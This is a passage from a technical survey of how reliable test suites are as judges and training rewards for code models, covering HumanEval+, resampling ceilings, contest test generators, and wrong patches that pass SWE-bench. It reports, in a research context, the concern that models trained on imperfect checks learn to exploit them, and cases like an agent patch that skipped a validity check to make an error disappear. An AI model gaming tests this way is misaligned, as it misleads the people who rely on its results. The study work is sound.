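| Model | Passed HumanEval | Passed HumanEval+ | Accepted programs that the new tests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
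| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 (14%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 (13%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 14 (12%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 7 (6%) |

The ranking also changed, because weak tests don't inflate every model's score equally. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, was three problems behind ChatGPT on the original tests and six ahead on the new ones. WizardCoder went from a tie with ChatGPT to a lead of only two problems, which could be chance.

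Liu and colleagues also looked for a small subset of the tests that would work almost as well. They kept the original tests and added just enough new ones to preserve some property of the full suite. The property they chose made a big difference for GPT-4's 20 wrong programs:

| Property preserved | Tests per problem | Wrong GPT-4 programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 4 |
| Mutants rejected | 11.4 | 9 |
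| Other models' wrong programs rejected | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 17 |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 20 |

Choosing tests that caught other models' mistakes was the best way to catch GPT-4's. This supports the concern that mutants don't closely match the errors a policy makes, though the suite chosen this way was slightly larger. The result also suggests that about 16 well-chosen tests per problem can give a trainer most of the benefit of a very large suite.

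To check the oracle, Liu and colleagues rewrote the 164 reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals: ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, tested for "the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30" without brackets around the "or" part. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejected every day above 30 in any month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests used such a date, so correct programs passed anyway. If EvalPlus had taken its expected outputs from this reference, it would have failed those correct programs.

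The team later extended the method to MBPP to create MBPP+, which did contain errors of that kind. The team withdrew 21 broken problems, leaving 378. Researchers at Princeton then found 28 more problems in which every program that passed the original tests failed the new ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a numerical comparison that crashed on large numbers. An all-or-nothing reward based on the tests for one of these problems would be zero for every rollout.

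### Sampling until a program passes

A popular way to get more out of a weak model is to let it write programs until one passes the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, the Princeton researchers Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued that false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass the tests, limit this method even with unlimited computing power. Sampling stops at the first program that passes, whether or not it is correct, and drawing more programs does not change the chance that an accepted one is wrong. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model cannot match it by resampling.

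"Inference Scaling fLaws" (2024) used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept programs and the enlarged suites to judge them. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relation between a model's accuracy and this share was nearly linear across several model families. Even with unlimited sampling, some of the weaker models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

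Their simplified mathematical model shows how the ceiling arises. Its numbers come from the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval. Easy problems make up 58% of the total, and each program for them is correct with probability 0.87. The other 42% are hard, and the probability is 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones.

On a hard problem, a program is correct with probability 0.13 and is a false positive with probability 0.87 × 0.25, or about 0.22. Only 0.13 / 0.35, or 37%, of accepted programs are therefore correct. On an easy problem the figure is 96%. With unlimited attempts every problem eventually gets an accepted program, and the share that is correct is

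$$0.58 \times 0.964 + 0.42 \times 0.374 \approx 0.716.$$

However many programs this model wrote, it would do worse than a model that gets 75% of problems right on its first attempt. The table shows this model's results as the number of attempts grows.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
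| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The success rate measured by the tests alone rises from 67% to 100% with repeated attempts. After the first few attempts, most of the remaining problems are hard, so the programs that then pass are more often wrong than correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, and unlimited sampling is worse than a single attempt.

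By the same calculation, the ceiling would be 89% if the tests rejected 95% of wrong programs instead of 75%. In the real data, the effect came mostly from problems with poor test suites. It also varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, false positives rose slowly and more attempts helped, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Some programs counted as wrong were debatable, because the problem description didn't say how to handle an unusual input such as an empty list.

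### From scoring to training

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are still in use. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) evaluates its models on HumanEval+, and *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes both benchmarks as stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The older benchmarks are also used for training. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that repair their own programs, notes that researchers usually train on APPS as well as evaluate on it.

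When tests are used only to evaluate a model, a wrong program that passes inflates its score, and anyone with the saved programs can correct the score by running them on better tests. If the tests also determine the reward in training, that error changes the model too. Running better tests afterwards can expose the change, but undoing it takes more training.

Going by the numbers from Llama 3.1 8B, a group of eight rollouts on a hard problem would contain on average one correct program and 1.7 wrong ones that pass. More than 60% of GRPO's upward push on hard problems would therefore go to wrong programs, about the same as in the leap-year group with three tests.

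In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues warned that they expected models trained on imperfect checks to learn to exploit the checks' weaknesses. They had the same concern about training sets made by keeping only the sampled programs that pass, because some of those programs would be wrong. Their experiments involved no training, but researchers have since compared models trained on MBPP's original tests with models trained on MBPP+.

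## Contest problems: generators, validators and checkers, 2022 to 2026

HumanEval and MBPP together have about 1,100 problems, and training a model by reinforcement learning usually takes many more. Programming contests can supply them. A contest problem states the input format, the allowed sizes and the expected output precisely. The program reads and prints text, so a machine can judge it, and a time limit makes slow methods fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CodeContests+* that more than 100,000 problems have both a public statement and a public correct solution.

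Contest sites mostly keep their tests private. AtCoder, a Japanese site, used to publish its official tests but no longer does, so He, Choi and colleagues (2025) had to rely on a partial archive of them in *HARDTESTGEN*. Submitting each program to the site and using its verdict as the reward is far too slow for training. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, also consider it unacceptable because automated submissions take capacity from human contestants. Researchers therefore write their own tests, and since 2025 most of this work has copied contest organisers' methods.

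### How contest setters build a suite

People who set problems for Codeforces write their tests with testlib, a C++ library that Mike Mirzayanov started in 2005. They keep the parts of each problem together in a web system called Polygon. Three of those parts are small programs:

- A *generator* prints a test input. Its options control the size and shape of the input, and a random seed varies the details.
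- A *validator* reads an input and rejects it if it breaks any rule in the problem statement.
- A *checker*, also called a special judge, reads the input, the contestant's output and the reference answer, and decides whether the output is acceptable.

On Codeforces, a user can *hack* another person's program by submitting an input that makes it fail. The validator checks the input first, and Codeforces adds inputs from successful hacks to the problem's tests.

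A contest version of the leap-year task shows what goes wrong without these parts. The input is two years, $a$ and $b$, with 1 ≤ $a$ ≤ $b$ ≤ 9999, and the program must print any leap year from $a$ to $b$, or −1 if there is none. The reference solution checks the years in order and prints the first leap year it finds.

Suppose there is no validator, and the generator picks two years at random. In about half of the inputs the larger year comes first, which makes them invalid. For "2024 2021" the reference solution has no years to try, so it prints −1. A correct program that starts by checking whether $a$ is a leap year prints 2024 and fails, which is a false negative. Invalid inputs can also cause false positives. If the suite consists of "2024 2021", "1990 1950" and "1897 1903", the expected output is −1 every time, and a program that always prints −1 passes.

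Suppose there is a validator but no checker, and the tests compare outputs as text. For "2021 2030" the reference solution prints 2024. A correct program that searches backwards from 2030 prints 2028 and fails. The AlphaCode team avoided such cases by keeping only inputs on which 30 correct solutions gave the same answer. In this problem, if some solutions search forwards and others backwards, that rule leaves only ranges with at most one leap year. A program that wrongly prints every leap year in the range would then pass.

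An incomplete checker also causes errors. One that tests only whether the output is a leap year would accept 2000 for the input "2021 2030", even though 2000 is outside that range.

### Producing the inputs

CodeContests made most of its tests by randomly changing existing inputs, which often breaks the rules of the problem. TACO, another large collection of contest problems, used a language model to write inputs directly. These inputs break the rules less often, but a model can't print a graph with a million points. Newer methods instead have a model write generators, which are programs that produce the inputs.

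In CodeContests+, the model uses the problem statement to list the constraints and mistakes that contestants might make, then writes a testlib generator and about 20 commands for running it. In one Codeforces problem, contestants must connect up to seven important squares of a garden with concrete while destroying as few flowers as possible. The generator's options set the garden's height and width, the number of important squares, and a pattern, such as squares in the corners or in a line. The commands range from a garden of one square to the maximum of 200 squares. Testlib computes the random seed from the text of the command, so the same command produces the same test on any machine, and adding a meaningless label produces a new one. Problems have 25 tests on average with one run per command and 98 with five.

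He and Choi's group built the HardTests dataset with a pipeline that produces four kinds of input. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly. It also writes a function that generates random inputs, which the pipeline runs 20 times. If the answers fall into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model instead writes a separate function for each category. In the leap-year problem, a range between two random years nearly always contains a leap year, so without a special function the answer would almost never be −1. For the fourth kind, which imitates hacks, the model describes flawed solutions and situations in which they would fail, then writes a function for each situation.

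An AtCoder problem shows why the fourth kind is useful. It gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row and asks for the longest walk to the right that never goes up. A model wrote a program that starts a new count from every square, which is correct but too slow. On random heights, most counts end after a step or two, so the program finishes in time, and it passed both TACO's tests and HardTests' random ones. One of the imitation hacks used heights that only decrease, which makes the program take about five billion steps and run out of time.

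*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses three generators to produce test inputs. One lists every possible small input, another produces random and extreme values, and the third builds inputs designed to make slow solutions exceed the time limit. AutoCode then removes duplicates and picks a final set that balances size, structure and difficulty.

### Rejecting invalid inputs

Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and 67.1% passed. The remaining tests, roughly a third, probably contained inputs that the problem statements rule out.

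In CodeContests+, models write both the generator and the validator. If the validator rejects an input, the system sends the error message, with the line number where possible, back to the model that wrote the generator, which then revises it. The system checks the validator by running it on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which must be valid. This catches a validator that is too strict but not one that ignores a constraint, because the samples satisfy every constraint. CodeContests+ has no automatic remedy for ignored constraints.

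AutoCode tests whether a validator accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones. A model writes ten valid inputs and 30 that break a rule by a small margin. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. This should catch many validators that accept invalid inputs. But the same model writes the inputs and the validators, so if it overlooks a constraint in the problem statement, the inputs may not test it and the validators may not enforce it.

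### Deciding which outputs are right

For each input, CodeContests+ takes the expected output from a solution that the contest site accepted. HardTests runs up to eight human solutions and looks for two that give equivalent answers on more than 90% of the inputs. It uses their shared answers as the expected outputs.

Because the 90% rule allows some disagreement, the filter can remove useful tests. Suppose one of the two solutions to the original leap-year task is correct and the other lacks the rule for years divisible by 400. They agree on nearly every year, so the pair meets the threshold. But they disagree on 2000, and if the filter drops inputs on which the solutions disagree, it drops the test that would catch the mistake.

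He and colleagues started with about 47,100 problems from 13 contest and practice sites. They removed problems that had no human solution or didn't use standard text input and output, which left 32,500. The pipeline produced tests for 26,600 of these, or 81.9%. In 6.6% of cases every supposedly correct solution was wrong, in 5.9% the agreement rule removed all the outputs, and in 3.7% the model produced no valid input. Generating tests cost 23 US cents per problem on average.

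About a quarter of Codeforces problems need a checker that accepts several answers, according to Wang's group, and the HardTests pipeline wrote special checkers for 25.4% of its problems. TACO has no special checkers, so its tests can reject correct programs even when there is only one right answer. For example, one AtCoder problem asks for the quotient of two numbers with an error of at most 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimal places failed TACO's tests because they compared the output as text.

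CodeContests+ provides ready-made checkers for common formats, such as decimal numbers with a tolerance, and has a model write a new one only when a problem allows several answers. The system then tests whether the new checker accepts the sample output. When the model makes a mistake, the checker usually rejects correct answers. AutoCode uses 40 example outputs to choose among three candidate checkers, much as it chooses validators.

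AutoCode also covers *interactive* problems, which CodeContests+ leaves out. In these, a program sends queries and receives replies before it gives its final answer, as in guessing a hidden number. The program that replies is called an interactor, and AutoCode chooses it using mutation testing, which is also used to score test suites. A model makes copies of the reference solution with small faults, and the system favours an interactor that accepts the original and rejects as many of the faulty copies as possible.

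All these methods need a correct human solution. For problems without one, researchers have had a model write a slow program that tries every possibility, which is easier to get right than a fast one. He and Choi's group tried this on 165 AtCoder problems. They used the slow program to compute the answers for ten small inputs and added one very large input to catch slow solutions. The tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs. An earlier method, AceCoder, had a model write inputs and outputs directly, and its tests accepted 32.5%. Both sets of tests rejected between 2% and 3% of correct programs.

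AutoCode uses the same idea to create new problems, and keeps a problem only if a fast and a slow solution agree on every test. The share of fast solutions that were correct rose from 86% to 94%, so about one problem in 17 still had a wrong reference solution.

### How often the suites are right

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct programs that a suite accepts, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. Researchers can estimate both rates because contest sites have millions of submissions with official verdicts. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem, for a total of 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems.

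In the original CodeContests, more than 4,000 problems had a TPR of at most 10% and a TNR of at least 90%. Their suites would look excellent on TNR alone, but they rejected nearly all solutions, correct or not, so a policy could almost never earn a reward on those problems. Wang's group attributes this to invalid inputs and missing checkers. With CodeContests+, the number of problems with good values on both rates rose by more than 80% using only 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in CodeContests.

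Zhou's group compared five suites on the 7,538 problems that all four earlier datasets share, using 13 correct and 13 wrong human submissions per problem. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the group's results, give the share of accepted programs that would be wrong if a policy wrote correct programs half of the time and a tenth of the time.

| Suite | TPR | TNR | Wrong among accepted, half correct | Wrong among accepted, a tenth correct |
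|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 13% | 56% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 11% | 53% |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 14% | 59% |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 14% | 59% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | 4% | 28% |

The last column matters most early in training or on hard problems. Four of the five suites would give more than half of their rewards to wrong programs, even though each rejects about 90% of wrong programs. The calculation assumes that a policy's mistakes are as easy to catch as those of human contestants, but they could be easier or harder.

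*AutoCode* also reports 98.7% agreement with official verdicts on a different set of 720 recent Codeforces problems. The submissions in that set came from language models, and a newer model wrote the tests (GPT-5 instead of o3). Zhou and colleagues could not run the rival methods there because the code was not public. The fair comparison is therefore on the 7,538 shared problems, where AutoCode reached 91.1% and HardTests, the best of the others, reached 81.0%.

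HardTests looks better on programs written by models. Its own evaluation measures *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct. The first three rows of the table cover 1,253 problems, and the last row covers 800 problems with human submissions.

| Who wrote the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 61.8% | 81.5% |
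| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| Human contestants | 81.5% | 77.9% | 79.1% |

He et al. attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes. Of the wrong programs from the three models, 30.0% failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those from people. HardTests has more large inputs, which expose slow programs. Because a policy in training is a model, the rates measured on model-written programs may be a better guide to its rewards than those measured on human submissions.

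The gap between HardTests and the other two suites may be exaggerated, however. For Codeforces problems, the researchers submitted to the site half of the programs for problems on which the three suites disagreed, but only 5% of those for problems on which the suites agreed. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the comparison gives too much weight to programs on which the suites differ.

### Attacks on accepted programs

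The methods described so far generate tests before seeing the programs they will judge. Shi and colleagues built a system that reads a particular program and looks for an input that breaks it, as a human hacker on Codeforces would. They ran it on about 6,000 submissions that passed the CodeContests+ tests but that the contest site had judged incorrect.

The system starts by repairing the validators and checkers. It attacks each validator with an invalid input that it should reject and an unusual but valid input that it should accept, such as one of the smallest size allowed. It attacks each checker with a plausible but wrong output and with a correct output that differs from the reference. After a successful attack, a model rewrites the faulty program. Before that, a second model verifies the supposedly correct outputs, because a mistake there would damage a working checker. Human experts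 had to write the repair in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

The attack begins with a model that analyzes the target program and can run it on small inputs. To check whether the program fails on a disconnected graph, for example, it can try one with two unconnected points. It can also calculate how many steps the program would need in the worst case. A generator then produces a full-size test that exploits the weakness. For programs that compare long texts by hashing them, a special generator constructs two different texts with the same hash. This generator was needed for only about 0.4% of submissions but succeeded every time.

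DeepSeek V3.2, the best attacker, broke 64.8% of its targets, all programs known to be wrong. When it could not reason at length before answering, it broke 23.8%.

The group measured each change to the suite on 1,000 problems that accept several answers:

| Suite | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 95.3% | 82.2% |
| With repaired validators | 95.5% | 82.1% |
| With repaired checkers as well | 96.6% | 84.0% |
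| With the attack tests as well | 96.4% | 96.1% |

The TNR dropped slightly after the first repair because some invalid inputs had made wrong programs fail by accident. The attack tests caused the large rise at the end. But the group wrote those tests to break submissions that had escaped the old suite, and seems to have calculated the TNR on the same pool. If so, the 96.1% measures how well the new tests catch known wrong programs, and they would probably catch a smaller share of new ones.

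The tests also lowered the scores of five model configurations by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points, which is a better sign that they generalise. The weakest model's score dropped the most. GPT-5-Mini moved ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash, but this means little because the gap between them was 0.2 points both before and after.

### What strictness costs

A program must pass every test to be accepted. Adding a test can therefore raise the TNR or leave it alone, and it can lower the TPR or leave it alone. If each test wrongly fails a correct program with a small probability $q$, independently of the others, a correct program passes $n$ tests with probability

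$$(1-q)^n.$$

If errors were independent, a suite of 100 tests would reject about 10% of correct programs at an error rate of 0.1% per test, and about 63% at a rate of 1%. Real errors cluster in particular problems, as the 4,000 broken suites in CodeContests show, so the tests reject many correct programs for some problems and none for others.

In Zhou's comparison, CodeContests accepted only 53.7% of correct programs. After Shi's group removed the invalid inputs, CodeContests accepted 99.0% of correct programs on problems with one answer. On problems with several answers, it accepted 84.7% once the group had also supplied its own checkers. The two groups used different problems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that invalid inputs and comparing outputs as text caused most of the rejections.

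The removal also made the suite appear less strict. Its TNR was 92.3% in Zhou's comparison but only 76% to 78% in Shi's. A suite that rejects correct programs for bad reasons probably rejects wrong ones for the same reasons, so repairing it makes it less strict.

Hard but valid tests can catch more wrong programs while rejecting only slightly more correct ones. Using the full HardTests suite instead of only GPT-4o's small inputs raised precision on programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 42.4% to 79.2%, while the share of correct programs accepted fell only from 92.3% to 91.7%. On human submissions, precision rose from 62.7% to 79.1%, and the share of correct programs accepted fell from 94.2% to 93.0%. The attack tests in *CodeHacker* raised the true negative rate by 12 points and lowered the true positive rate by 0.2 points.

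Shi and colleagues argue that even this small drop is a correction, because some officially accepted programs are wrong. Wang's group found one such program, which passed all the official tests for a Codeforces problem but printed 2 instead of the correct 3 on one of the group's generated inputs. A lower TPR can therefore mean that a suite is better than the official one, but it can also mean that a validator missed a constraint or that a checker rejected a valid answer. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the failed programs.

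Correct programs can also fail because of time limits, if they run on a computer that is slower than the contest site's or that is running many programs at once. Wang's group reserved two processor cores for each run to keep the timing steady, and Shi's group copied the Codeforces compiler setup. A trainer who instead relaxes the time limit accepts more correct programs but also more slow ones, and slow programs make up nearly a third of the models' errors in the HardTests data.

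Another option is to drop problems whose suites are inaccurate. Wang's group released a subset of CodeContests+ containing only problems whose suites accept at least 90% of correct submissions and reject at least 90% of wrong ones. This filter works only for problems with enough labelled submissions of both kinds. If both rates are exactly 90% and a policy writes a correct program one time in ten, half of the programs the suite accepts will still be wrong.

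### First training results

He et al. trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests. The runs differed only in which dataset's tests they used. The reward was all-or-nothing. The researchers took the best version of each model from the first 100 training steps and scored it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems in C++.

| Model | Solved in one try | Solved in 10 tries |
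|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained on TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained on HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With ten tries, the model trained on HardTests solved about eight more problems than the one trained on TACO. With one try, its lead over the TACO model was under three problems, and its gain over the untrained model was about one.

Another experiment from the same paper suggests that chance can produce gaps of one or two points on these 105 problems, so such gaps are weak evidence. The group fine-tuned the same model on about 5,000 of the model's own solutions. It solved 36.0% of the problems in one try when trained only on solutions that passed the HardTests suite, 34.0% when trained only on solutions that failed it, and 32.8% when trained on a random mixture. Solution quality doesn't plausibly explain why the mixture did worse than failures alone.

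Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model that they first trained on examples of reasoning. Training with the tests from CodeContests+ instead of CodeContests raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved in one try from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. They used the same problems for both runs, but seem to have chosen them from the subset on which the new tests were accurate. That would favour CodeContests+, since they did not similarly select problems on which the old tests worked well.

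In *CodeHacker*, a Qwen3-4B model trained on suites with the attack tests solved more LiveCodeBench problems in five tries than models trained without them, at every difficulty level. All three groups found that their own stronger tests helped, but the gains were much smaller than the improvements in the suites' accuracy.

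## Bug-fixing tasks: tests taken from pull requests, 2023 to 2026

Unlike contest programming, most professional programming changes existing software, and the request is often a few sentences from a user who has noticed something wrong. SWE-bench, a benchmark Princeton researchers released in 2023, collects such requests. As OpenAI describes it, an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) gets a code repository and a description of a problem, and has to write a patch that resolves it. The tests come from the developers who fixed the problem in the real project.

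### From a bug report to a task

Open-source projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, track problems as *issues*. A developer with a fix submits a *pull request*, a set of changes that other developers review before merging it into the project. SWE-bench collected pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue, added tests, and had code that still installed and tests that passed after the fix. This left 2,294 tasks, each with an issue, the code before the fix, the developers' patch (the gold patch) and the tests.

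*Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check that a patch resolves the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the gold patch, so they check that a patch hasn't broken something else. The agent sees neither kind, and its patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

Suppose a calendar library identifies leap years by checking only whether the year divides by 4, and a user opens an issue because it classifies 1900 as a leap year. A developer adds the missing rules for years divisible by 100 and by 400, and adds a test for 1900 to a file that already tests 2023 and 2024.

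| Test | Old code | Gold patch | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (yes) | passes | passes | pass-to-pass |
| 2023 (no) | passes | passes | pass-to-pass |
| 1900 (no) | fails | passes | fail-to-pass |

A patch that adds the 100 rule but omits the 400 rule passes all three tests, even though it gets the year 2000 wrong, which the old code got right.

Developers write such tests for a fix that they and their reviewers also read, so it is reasonable to test only the case in the issue and perhaps one or two others. The same tests are too loose for judging a patch that nobody reads. They can also be too strict. If the developer puts the century rule in a new function called `is_century` and tests that function directly, a correct patch without a function of that name fails.

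SWE-bench is small for training, and a model trained on its tasks can't be fairly evaluated on them. Two projects from 2025 created separate training tasks that are checked the same way. SWE-smith starts from a repository whose tests pass and introduces a bug, for example by having a model rewrite a function or altering an operator, as in mutation testing. It keeps the bug if at least one test now fails. The failing tests become the fail-to-pass tests, the others become the pass-to-pass tests, the original code is the reference solution, and a model writes the issue. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories.

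R2E-Gym builds tasks from commits, the individual changes in a project's history, so it doesn't need issues written by people. A model writes the issue from the commit and the failing tests, and also writes tests where the commit has none. R2E-Gym has about 8,100 tasks, and Together AI used some of them in the training run with the five-minute time limit.

SWE-smith's tests existed before its bugs, so they are less likely to depend on one particular fix. But a task needs only one failing test to qualify, and the tests may not check everything the bug broke. Researchers have since found wrong patches that pass the tests in both sets of tasks.

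### Tests that the evaluation left out

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so some wrong patches pass even though the project already has tests that would catch them. If the calendar library tested the year 2000 in a different file, the evaluation would miss an error in that year.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often this happens. They took 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of 93 developers. For each patch they ran every test file in the project and looked for tests that the gold patch passed and the agent's patch failed. They reran those tests 20 times on the gold patch to remove any that fail at random, and ignored tests of coding conventions such as trailing whitespace. They found that 68 patches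 (7.8%) failed at least one remaining test, and no longer counting these as solved lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. This is the firmest evidence of wrong patches in the benchmark, because the patches fail the projects' own tests.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the software that reads test results also had errors. SWE-bench extracts the name and result of each test from a text log by searching for patterns. In Django, a web framework, a test's log entry could take up two lines, and the software then recorded the test's description, "Regression for #9362", as its name. Correcting the software changed the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and for 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset. The corrected lists exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. Of the 169 wrong patches the paper found in Verified, 77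 were found only through this correction, without any new tests.

### Wrong patches that pass

The earliest of these studies, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), manually reviewed 251 patches from SWE-agent, which used GPT-4 and had a leading score at the time. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch and settled disagreements by discussion. They concluded that 78 of the 251 (31%) had passed because of weak tests: 32 incorrect fixes, 37 incomplete ones and 9 that changed different files or functions from those the developers changed.

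Some of these labels may be wrong. A patch can fix a bug by changing a different file, so the nine may include correct fixes. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect fix also looks doubtful. In a Django class that stores a set's elements as the keys of a dictionary, the gold patch reverses the dictionary and the agent's patch reverses its keys. The paper describes the outputs as entirely different, but reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described would behave the same.

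Weak tests explain only part of the study's headline drop in SWE-agent's score, from 12.47% to 3.97%. The drop also includes 82 patches for which the issue or its comments already contained the solution. That makes the task a poor measure of ability, but the patch may still be correct. The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which is 35 patches higher than the 3.97% figure. The same number of patches were officially counted as solved even though their logs didn't confirm that every test had passed. Subtracting only the 78 patches blamed on weak tests from the 286 official successes would give a score of about 9.1%.

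Aleithan's group then used the same method to collect 548 newer issues. On these, AutoCodeRover, an agent using GPT-4o, produced 21 correct patches and 25 that passed but looked wrong. A simpler system using GPT-4 produced four correct patches and 19 suspicious ones. As with the hard problems in APPS, when a model rarely produces a correct answer, most of its accepted answers are wrong.

Wang, Pradel and Liu replaced most of the reading with differential testing. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that the developers' tests call on the way to the changed code. It sends GPT-4o mini up to ten of these functions, one at a time, along with both patches, and prompts it to write a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. PatchDiff runs each resulting test 20 times per patch to discard unstable ones. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%).

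One of the tasks came from SymPy, a mathematics library. When automatic evaluation was off, creating a point with real coordinates failed with an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let imaginary coordinates through. PatchDiff exposed this by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate.

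A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't make clear which behaviour was right. In one undecided case, saving a figure in Matplotlib, a plotting library, caused a crash. The agent's patch fixed the crash but left the figure without its canvas (the object that draws it) after reloading. The gold patch kept the canvas available, but the issue didn't mention the canvas.

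Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. This inflates scores by 6.2 points according to the paper's abstract and 6.4 according to its body. The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

UTBoost also compares patches with the gold patch. GPT-4o picks where a new test belongs in the project's test files and writes up to 61 versions of it. Two of the researchers reviewed every case where the agent's patch and the gold patch gave different results. For example, an issue in Seaborn, another plotting library, asked for a curve-fitting function to cope with missing data. The original test removed values from both inputs at once. One patch dropped the missing values from each input separately. It passed the original test but raised an error when only one input had gaps.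 In total, the new tests exposed weak test suites in 36 tasks.

### Tests from deliberately wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), led by the same researcher as UTBoost, used a more aggressive method. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, writes more tests, then loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch. The system next finds the lines that feed data to the patch or use its results, and asks for tests that run any still uncovered.

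GPT-5 then writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three model judgments decide by majority whether each patch concerns the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the gold patch. In a check, the models and a person agreed on 98 of 100 such patches about whether the behaviour differed. The system adds tests to reject the wrong patches that still pass, and loosens tests that reject patches equivalent to the gold one.

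The researchers applied the new suites to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The suites rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), across 251 of the 500 tasks. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, in ten tasks. GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for coverage raised this to 198, and using the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

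The strengthened suites changed the ranking of all 30 agents. The table shows six of them.

| Agent | Original score | Score with added tests | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 → 8 |
| EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 → 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5 → 6 |
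| Sonar's agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 → 2 |

The original scores of the 30 agents are within 8.4 points of each other, while their losses range from 10.6 to 18.4 points, so large changes in rank are unsurprising. UTBoost had less effect on the leaderboards of December 2024, where it changed 11 of 45 ranks on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%, but both had 53.6% after the corrections.

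The 19.8% figure depends on every rejected patch being wrong. SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks, found that the new tests for 53 of them checked for details specific to the gold patch, and rewrote those tests before reporting the result. Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, the suites reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of correct patches that the suites reject. It also sorts 100 rejected patches by type of mistake, mostly faulty logic (47%) and incomplete fixes (35%). Every category is a kind of error, so the sorting can't show how many of the patches were right.

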